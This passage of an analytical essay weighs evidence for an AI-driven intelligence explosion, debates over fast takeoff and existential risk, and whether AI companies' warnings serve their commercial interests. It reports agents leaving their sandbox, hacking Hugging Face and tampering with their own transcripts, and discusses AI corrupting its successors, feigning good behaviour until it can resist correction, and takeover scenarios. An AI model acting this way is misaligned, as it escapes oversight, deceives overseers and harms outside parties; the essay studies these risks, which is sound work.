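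The model's 64% win rate does not show that it has better judgement than the researchers, because the company had picked moments when people went wrong. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person's choice had been good, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is better evidence than the 64% figure itself. It suggests that AI is learning to make the small decisions that fill most of a researcher's day. Larger decisions, such as which problem to spend a year on, remain untested.

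Anthropic argues that this may be enough. Like Clark in his forecast, it thinks that most progress comes from patient engineering. If people only had to choose research directions, which is a few percent of the work, each person could direct far more research. The argument is reasonable, but someone who directs ten times as many projects has a tenth of the time to think about each, and may choose directions less well.

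### A one-off speed-up or a compounding one

METR's measurement compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. A figure of 1.9 could result from a pace that doubled once and then held steady, or from one that was still accelerating in October 2026. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites a similar exercise by Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both extrapolations assume that the speed-up will keep growing, but a single average for the past year can't show whether it will.

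The next year of scores should help show whether AI's contribution is growing, because a fixed uplift can't keep progress at twice the old pace for long. In the earlier example, *r* is 1 and efficiency normally triples each year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress and then became no more helpful, the pace would fall to 1.4 times the old one after six months and 1.2 times after a year, as the easier discoveries ran out. Software would end up twice as efficient as it would have been without AI, a lead of less than eight months. With a higher *r*, the pace would fall more slowly. If Anthropic's models are still improving twice as fast in late 2027, AI's contribution must have grown, or research must be getting harder more slowly than this example assumes.

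A pace of progress that keeps rising would be stronger evidence of compounding than one that is faster but steady. A company that stays at double its old speed makes four years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in two years, while one that doubles its speed again in the second year makes six. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to date each model from when the company's own staff began using it, as METR did for some of Anthropic's models. Release dates alone would miss models that the company uses in its research but never sells.

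The source of any further uplift also matters. Anthropic could get more help from AI by moving chips from other uses to its agents, but only until it has no more chips to move. Better models can help produce models that are better still. A company could distinguish these two sources by giving some of its researchers an older model, or the same model with a smaller token budget, and comparing what each group achieves. The result would also help to show whether the loop has crossed the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated.

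Evidence from elsewhere would help to rule out causes peculiar to Anthropic. If Anthropic sped up partly because it was catching up with OpenAI and Google, its speed-up should fade as it draws level, and theirs should be smaller. Records of discoveries would avoid the problem of benchmarks becoming too easy. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records for METR to see whether language models had made discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms more frequent. The records on algorithms are the most relevant to the loop, although AI companies keep many of their best methods secret.

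Anthropic may already have the quickest test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. The data it gave METR included forecasts of how a future model would perform. Outsiders could have compared these with the model's real scores when it arrived, but Anthropic redacted them.

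## Whether a fast takeoff makes existential catastrophe likely

Suppose the speed-up at Anthropic does compound, and within a few years the leading companies make a decade's worth of AI progress each year. That progress alone would harm nobody, so the argument for catastrophe also requires AI systems with aims that differ from ours, developers who fail to notice this or correct it in time, and enough power for the systems to do lasting damage. In the version where people are the danger, a government or company wants control and nobody manages to stop it. Premise 5, that gains in AI research carry over quickly into power in the world, accounts for the power, and premise 6, that nobody can reliably control the result, accounts for the other conditions.

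The usual reason to expect diverging aims is the way developers train AI. Post-training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so a system may learn to pursue high scores instead of what the scores are meant to measure. The difference may not show until the system meets a situation unlike its training. Bostrom and others also argue for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal.

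That argument shows that power is useful, but a catastrophe requires more than that. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by five o'clock would gain little from seizing the world's electricity supply. To be dangerous on the largest scale, a system must have ambitious or long-lasting aims, and taking power must, by its own estimate, serve those aims better than cooperating with people.

In 2026 some of these ingredients appeared together in a milder form. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on tests of hacking ability, coordinated over an improvised message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents had pursued something their developers did not want, and OpenAI discovered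 this only afterwards, but the agents did not have the power to do irreversible harm.

### What developers lose when progress speeds up

OpenAI and outside researchers could investigate the Hugging Face incident while models were still much like the ones that had misbehaved. Suppose it takes three months to understand and fix such a failure. If progress were ten times faster, models would improve in that time by as much as they now do in two and a half years, and the fix might suit a kind of system that nobody uses any more. Ord makes the related point that if each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society may never encounter the moderately dangerous systems whose failures it could have learned from.

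According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would assess the risks of new models, warned that self-improvement could cause a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to anticipate or react to.

If time to learn is so valuable, it also matters when developers get it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case its authors could find for a view they associate with OpenAI. They argue that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that a takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon, so it makes sense to start sooner. A software intelligence explosion would defeat the purpose of starting early, because developers would have given up time before the takeoff without getting the slow takeoff they hoped for.

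Safety research would also advance during an explosion. Chan and colleagues count faster safety research among the things that could soften the impact, since automated researchers can work on safety too. The benefit depends on how much safety research speeds up relative to capabilities research. If both move ten times as fast, each step in capability comes with as much safety work as it does now. If capabilities research moves ten times as fast and safety research only three times, each step comes with less than a third as much.

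There is some reason to expect the worse ratio. AI speeds up work most where a computer can check the results, and much safety research concerns things nobody knows how to check, such as whether a system behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's agents did very well on the problem of weak models supervising strong ones, but people had already worked out how to score that problem. A company in a close race may also assign few of its automated researchers to safety.

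Laws and public services would probably speed up even less. Chan and colleagues think this matters least in computer security, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, although defenders still have to get organisations to install the fixes. Biology is more worrying. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into each person. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring would hold back defence more than attack in this case.

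### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

Clark fears that small, unintended errors would compound over many generations of AI. Ord adds that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. It would have many opportunities to do this if it wrote the practice problems for its successor, graded the answers and reported the results.

People might catch this by checking the work, if they still had the expertise, but Chan and colleagues note that recent systems have already become harder to oversee. Companies could use other AI systems to check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable.

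An AI that does all of a company's research could corrupt the next model even if progress stayed at its ordinary pace, so this danger comes more from automation than from speed. Slower progress would, however, give the company more time to discover the corruption, and more people would still remember how to look for it.

### Small leads that become large ones

Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues think a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. A few people with secret access to the best system might use it to try to persuade key officials, with arguments tailored to each. Later, a ruler whose clerks, police and soldiers were mostly AI would need far fewer people to cooperate,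 and one reason coups fail is that such people refuse.

A country might also threaten or attack a rival to prevent an explosion it expected. This would only require its leaders to believe premises 1 to 5, which could all be false.

AI methods spread, however. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and they think this could help preserve checks on power. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Wide access also helps people who want to do harm, so it makes a dictatorship less likely but an engineered epidemic more likely.

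None of these dangers requires an AI with aims of its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a century of technological progress in a few years would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. It mentions new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, races to claim resources in space and the treatment of digital beings whose welfare might matter morally. Many of these could go badly without causing an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it is more or less permanent, and past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, subordinates rebelled or other countries intervened. Whether AI could prevent all of these endings is a separate question from how fast it improves.

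### How much Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares need an explosion

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* depends heavily on a fast takeoff, which gives the first superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals would give such a system reasons to take resources that people need. Because the takeoff is fast, no comparable system exists to oppose it, and its developers have no experience with anything like it. If several companies went through a takeoff together over ten years, Bostrom would need a different explanation of why nobody intervened. One part of his case would hold at any speed, because an AI that expected its developers to correct it might behave well until it was strong enough to resist them.

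*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so the systems will end up with strange aims nobody chose. A superintelligence with such aims, they argue, would have no use for people and would kill them all, so governments must halt the development of more powerful AI everywhere. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls a rapid takeoff through self-improvement "decently likely" but says the book's conclusion doesn't depend on it, only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility of a fast takeoff matters because it means people have to act early.

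Collier disputes their claim in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. The book says that humanity gets only one try at building a superintelligence safely. Collier thinks this makes failure certain only if developers can learn almost nothing about the dangerous system from earlier ones. If AI improves gradually, they can practise on systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

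Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book deliberately tells a story in which the AI cannot improve itself much until it has taken over. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. People have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but they would get only one attempt, because failure would kill everyone. Likewise, developers can learn something from a weak AI that attempts a takeover and fails, but they gain no experience with an AI that would succeed.

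The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives an example of how a mechanism for correcting mistakes can fail. In 1982 NASA sent new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect the ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update, and NASA permanently lost contact with it. Developers would have the same problem with an AI that stopped accepting corrections, even if they had built it slowly.

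Harms is right that an irreversible failure leaves no second try, whatever the pace, but how likely the first try is to fail depends partly on how much practice people have had. In a comment on his essay, Collier argued that there may be a wide range of ability in which AI exceeds human experts but still could not overthrow humanity by itself. What happens in that range would depend partly on how people responded. She also wrote that she would agree with a book claiming an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone dies, but she rejects the certainty in the actual title. A sudden jump in ability would support that certainty by removing the chance to practise, but the weaker claim that superintelligence would be very dangerous doesn't depend on such a jump.

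The two sides disagree about whether the book's story contains a jump. Its AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours one night and devises a workable plan to escape. Collier reads this as an AI suddenly gaining a new ability and a new desire. Another reader replied that Sable had had such thoughts before but lacked the skill to act on them. A reviewer with some sympathy for both positions wrote in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* that Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to broaden their case but still sounded as if they were assuming the older picture of a sudden takeoff.

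### Catastrophe without an explosion

The catastrophe described in Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) could follow a takeoff of almost any speed. He expects AI to make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and a company might grow richer on paper while losing real control of its resources. The figures would keep improving while people understood less and less about what was happening. Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because this earns trust. In a war or natural disaster, many of them might fail at the same time, and people would be too dependent on them to recover.

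*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI even if no AI system seeks it. On this argument, governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that dependence weakens if AI takes over these roles. Companies and countries that keep slower, more expensive humans in charge fall behind their competitors, and people who have lost their economic importance find it harder to defend their political rights. An intelligence explosion would compress this process into a few years, but the incentives would be the same if it took fifty.

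The slowness is a difficulty for these arguments, because voters and governments would have decades to notice that things were going wrong and change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that people would lose influence faster than they could organise to keep it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not have to show this, because in their scenarios people have no time to organise.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that an intermediate case is possible, in which feedback loops other than the one in algorithms make society change 10 or even 100 times as fast over five to twenty years, without superintelligence. Many of the dangers that Chan and colleagues describe would arise on that schedule too. Governments would have time to pass laws, but perhaps not to see how the laws worked before circumstances changed again.

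### Whether skill at AI research becomes power

The objections to premise 5 start from what a takeover would involve. Collier notes that biological manufacturing plays a large part in the book's scenario and in earlier ones from MIRI. The biologists she has spoken to doubt that an AI could design what these scenarios require without many rounds of slow laboratory experiments, because the data are missing and simulations are not accurate enough. She suspects that persuading people and predicting events have similar limits. Chan and colleagues allow that even AI superhuman at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time.

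The AI might also improve mainly in the narrow abilities that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from broad ones. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 80% as long as the one before. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 10 points to the AI's broad ability on some scale, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches 20 points. Broad ability also grows more slowly with each doubling, at about 63% of its previous pace, even though algorithmic efficiency is growing explosively.

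Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems, while a shortage of data might hold AI back elsewhere. They add that a narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to other work.

But a takeover might not require every ability. Hacking is similar to programming, and an AI that was good at it could steal money and pay people to do physical work. Harms notes that the AI in the book takes over without molecular machines. It does develop viruses, though, so Collier's objection about biology still applies to that story. Some of the other dangers require even fewer abilities. A company or government that already has factories, an army and legal authority could gain a great deal from AI that was superhuman only at hacking and planning. Premise 5 is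 therefore easier to defend when people supply the kinds of power the AI lacks than when the AI has to start from nothing.

Chan and colleagues hope that uneven progress would give society time to respond, but that depends on which abilities come first. If AI can help design viruses before there are safeguards against misuse, uneven progress makes things worse.

### Multiplying the premises

An argument with many steps can be weak overall even if each step looks strong. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, without mentioning an intelligence explosion in any of them. He gave them probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5%, but that 5% was much too low an estimate.

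The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same method, with five stages, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and also reached a low estimate. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms objects that this method makes almost any claim look less likely. Even if the chance of things going wrong is 90% at each of five stages, the chance of their going wrong at all five is only 59%, and at 80% per stage it is about 33%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

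Multiplying the probabilities is correct, provided each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true. If premises 1 to 4 turned out to be true, we would have learned that AI can master difficult research and that the expected obstacles did not stop it, so premise 5 should seem more likely than it does today.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Give each of the six premises a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, or about 12%. Now suppose that the premises share a hidden cause, namely whether intelligence is the sort of thing that more computing and better methods keep improving. There is an even chance that it is, in which case each premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it is not, each has a 50% chance. Each premise taken alone still has a 70% chance, but the chance that all six hold is now

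0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 27%

This is more than twice the first answer, even though no single premise has become more likely. But dependence between the premises can't make their conjunction more likely than the least likely premise, so someone who gives premise 5 a 2% chance can ignore this reply.

A single chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen some other way. The total risk, including these, is the chance of an explosion times the risk if there is one, plus the chance of no explosion times the risk if there isn't. The table shows this total for three imaginary people who disagree about how dangerous speed is, and all its numbers are made up.

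| What the person believes | Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | Total if an explosion has a 10% chance | Total if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is the main danger | 30% | 1% | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| Slow routes are nearly as dangerous | 12% | 8% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Superintelligence will come and is deadly at any speed | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Evidence about the returns to research or the shortage of chips can change the estimated risk fourfold for someone who thinks speed is the main danger. It hardly changes the estimate of someone who fears slower routes to catastrophe, and it does not change the estimate of someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone however fast it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this last position, so a better case against an explosion would not reassure them.

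People who accept a low total probability often still want governments to act, because the possible loss is so large. Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A policy that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9% would then save eight million lives on average. Caution can also do harm, which we can count in the same way. The policy would still be worthwhile if it delayed medical advances that would have saved two million people, but not if they would have saved ten million, unless we also count future generations. Anyone can invent a tiny probability of an enormous disaster, so the argument also needs evidence that the chance is not negligible.

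The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the evidence doesn't justify near-certainty about an AI takeover. In remarks quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk between 1% and 40%. He wants to pursue most of the many measures that would each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and he considers many of them easy wins.

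## Whether the claims serve the companies that make them

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI and need enormous sums of money to keep building it. Several kinds of critic think talk of an intelligence explosion helps these companies, but they disagree about how, and some of their accusations contradict one another.

### Advertising, distraction, regulation and racing

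One accusation is that warnings about a technology can also advertise it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as alarming instead of exciting. For example, a critic who warns that social media can control people's minds is also telling advertisers that it works. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They think people who predict an AI apocalypse and people who predict an AI paradise are both wrong to believe that the technology is about to become immensely powerful.

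Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres are more concerned that such talk leaves out the harm companies do now. In a 2024 article they traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call TESCREAL and connect with eugenics. They argue that companies can pose as guardians of humanity's distant future while avoiding responsibility for present harms, such as exploiting the workers who label their data and selling systems that discriminate.

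The claim about distraction is partly testable. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators may behave differently, since they have time to pass only a few bills.

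Others suspect the companies of wanting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). Anthropic rejects the description. Regulation can work this way. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb it, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half its revenue on compliance. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small firms. The strictest duties in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Anthropic's endorsement of that law is therefore poor evidence of a plan to hurt start-ups.

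Critics also say the argument gives people an excuse to race. If a small lead could become decisive during an explosion, any company or country that considers itself responsible has a reason to reach superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the argument this way in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China. He also started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

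These accusations partly conflict. Bender and Hanna think the danger is imaginary, so they see the warnings as false advertising. People who object to the race mostly think the danger is real and accuse the companies of ignoring their own warnings. Evidence that a company sincerely believes what it says would help clear it of false advertising but make its racing look worse.

### Anthropic's path to the stock market

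Anthropic is the best test case because it published its strongest warnings about self-improvement in 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), the company confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) on 1 June. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, in which Favaro and Clark wrote that AI able to build its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

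In their essay, Favaro and Clark supported having the option to slow down, and thought a pause worthwhile only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms. Some headlines nonetheless described the essay as a call for a global pause. Nolan reported that the essay's timing made some observers wonder whether the company was stirring up hype. The company had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion.

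The timing alone shows little. Clark had published his forecast of automated research a month earlier, and companies spend many months preparing to sell shares, so almost anything Anthropic published that spring would have looked well timed. A better test is whether the company gives anything up by issuing the warnings. An offer to stop if everybody else stops requires no sacrifice until they agree. In February, Anthropic had dropped a more demanding promise, to stop training its models if they became too capable for it to be sure they were safe. Semafor quoted an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

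In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. His first concern, according to Brinsa, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may still be sincere, just as a rich person can campaign for higher taxes without voluntarily paying more in the meantime. But his call doesn't prove it, and Anthropic profits from its speed as long as nobody agrees to slow down.

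Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the warnings some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings. The prospectus's section on risks runs to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in the filing by Facebook's parent company, Meta.

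Mowshowitz read the document closely and formed a different impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal business. On his reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

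If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's sales pitch was more direct than the kind Vinsel described. The company could offer investors self-improvement as a commercial advantage, so it did not need to frighten them into believing that its technology was powerful.

Anthropic had a motive to make such claims. An amended filing in early November showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A company in this position needs investors to believe that its business will become many times larger, and self-improving AI is one of the few prospects that could justify that belief.

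Anthropic also has more freedom than most companies to put safety ahead of profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to race its competitors, though its need for their money might push it to do so.

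### The threshold in the prospectus

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. This statement probably first appeared in the amended filing, which Rijo says contained new text on AI safety.

The threshold belongs to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, in the version that took effect in July. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

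- it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research;
- the automation of research by AI could plausibly explain this, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold is harder to reach than it sounds because the doubling is measured against the *fastest* earlier rate. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average, but 13 points a year during their best sustained stretch, they would have to gain 26 points a year to meet the threshold, rather than 20. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, but the comparison was with an average for an earlier period, so it does not show whether Anthropic met the threshold. In other ways the threshold is easy to reach, because the company only has to expect the doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible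 cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already reached it.

Anthropic's own staff make this judgement, and reasonable people could disagree about it. Meeting the threshold would also fall far short of an intelligence explosion, since doubling the pace of progress would fit only two years' worth into one.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

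According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Investors still paid over $81 billion for shares in the largest IPO on record, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

The signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone; Émile Torres, who regards much of that way of thinking as a harmful ideology; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They could all sign because the statement takes no position on whether an explosion is likely. The signatures therefore support a complaint about Anthropic's conduct but are not evidence for or against the argument itself.

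The Center for AI Safety's charge about lobbying also conflicts with Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic wants rules that would slow its rivals, while the Center thinks the company has worked to weaken safety rules. Both could be right about different bills, but we can't determine that from a general suspicion that the company is self-interested. Some of the critics have commercial interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes freely downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded one AI company, xAI, and runs another. If a commercial motive were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss theirs as well.

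### What a motive does and does not show

Good published the argument decades before any of these companies existed, and several of their founders believed some version of it before they had anything to sell. The argument therefore did not begin as a marketing slogan, but this history doesn't show whether the companies describe it honestly now. They could exaggerate the argument even if it is sound.

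Some of the scientists who take the danger seriously are fairly independent of the companies. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Their support counts for more than that of Clark, whose company benefits. Still, the warning they signed in September had co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, was also an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn.

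A motive does not make a claim false, but it affects how much we learn from hearing it. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI research is about to speed up dramatically. If a company would announce this nine times out of ten whether or not it was true, its announcement tells you nothing, and you should stay at 30%. Now suppose an outside scientist would give the same warning 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her warning should raise your estimate to

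(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

The sensible response to a self-interested company is therefore to give its assurances little weight and ask for its data. Assuming the opposite of what it says would be a mistake.

People also defend the prospectus by pointing out that companies are legally liable for what they put in one, but this liability encourages companies to warn too much. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of new shares can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact, even if the company did not mean to deceive them. Investors sue over risks that a company hid, and seldom over listed risks that never happened, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. The warning about existential risks therefore reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks they are.

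The sentence about the threshold is somewhat better evidence, because it describes the company's near future and its measurements. If those measurements had shown no acceleration, investors who bought shares in the hope of self-improving AI might have grounds to sue, although the word "may" gives the company some protection.

### A report that understated the speed-up

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is hard to explain if the company simply exaggerated to impress investors. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but, in its view, "not yet by a factor of 2".

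METR read a private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which the public version left out. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". This fits METR's judgement that the July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

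Anthropic's statements about its speed changed from one document to the next. The September figure is from Mowshowitz, who takes it from the company's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5.

| Date in 2026 | Document | How much faster |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2, possibly more |
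| September | Report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| November | Share prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold, which is 2 |

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, was also more reassuring than its evidence justified. METR agreed in its review that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone.

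A more complicated theory of self-interest can explain this pattern. A company wants to look safe in a report on risk and powerful in a document for investors, so it might round down in August and up in November. But a theory that allows for either exaggeration or understatement, depending on which helps the company, can explain almost any statement the company makes. It is also possible that Anthropic's researchers, who were unsure whether the figure was above or below two, changed their minds after three more months of progress. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see what the company's data showed on the date of each document.

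### OpenAI and the new start-ups

OpenAI has made equally bold claims, often in a more cheerful tone. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and called AI's contribution to AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". That October he said OpenAI planned to follow its automated research intern with a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

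Investors have also put money directly into the idea. In addition to Recursive Superintelligence's $500 million, Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million in January 2026. Two former Google researchers founded Ricursive to have AI design the chips that AI runs on.

These cases suggest that companies can raise large sums on the promise of self-improvement without dwelling on the danger. If Anthropic's warnings are marketing, they are probably aimed less at investors than at others whose trust it wants, such as researchers who would not work for a careless company, or governments and customers looking for a cautious supplier. The investments are weak evidence that runaway self-improvement will occur, because someone who expects a hundredfold return from success can reasonably invest even if they think failure is much more likely.

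### Whether belief follows the employer

If the argument came mainly from commercial interest, belief in it should be concentrated among people whose employers gain from it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked for nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

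They found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw large obstacles, such as the difficulty of judging which new ideas are good. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth.

The divide was much smaller over whether the prospect is dangerous. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 14 of the 25 worked in industry or had left a leading AI company, so at least six of the 20 were in neither group. Concern about automated research therefore extends beyond people whose companies might profit from it.

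The participants offered three explanations for the divide. Some said that the leading companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress are the ones who join those companies. One said that people inside the companies have seen first-hand how fast AI has improved and how often sceptics have been wrong. All three could be true, but outsiders should move towards the insiders' view only to the extent that it comes from what insiders have seen rather than from who gets hired.

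Academics have incentives to be sceptical. One participant said that people who discuss such ideas at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that they might lose funding. A professor said that academics who aren't critical seem not to know enough. Academic scepticism is therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring bias in industry.

Former employees would be a better test because they know a company from the inside but no longer depend on its approval, though some may still own shares. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path is, but four people are far too few to support a conclusion. Following the same researchers as they join or leave companies would show more.

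The study also has a selection problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 agreed to take part. The team found some of those it invited by searching for papers on self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and others through its own contacts or at relevant workshops, so people who already took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to help sort the participants' positions. David Krueger, another member of the team, later signed the statement against Anthropic, so he is unlikely to have been promoting the company.

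### What redaction does to outside checking

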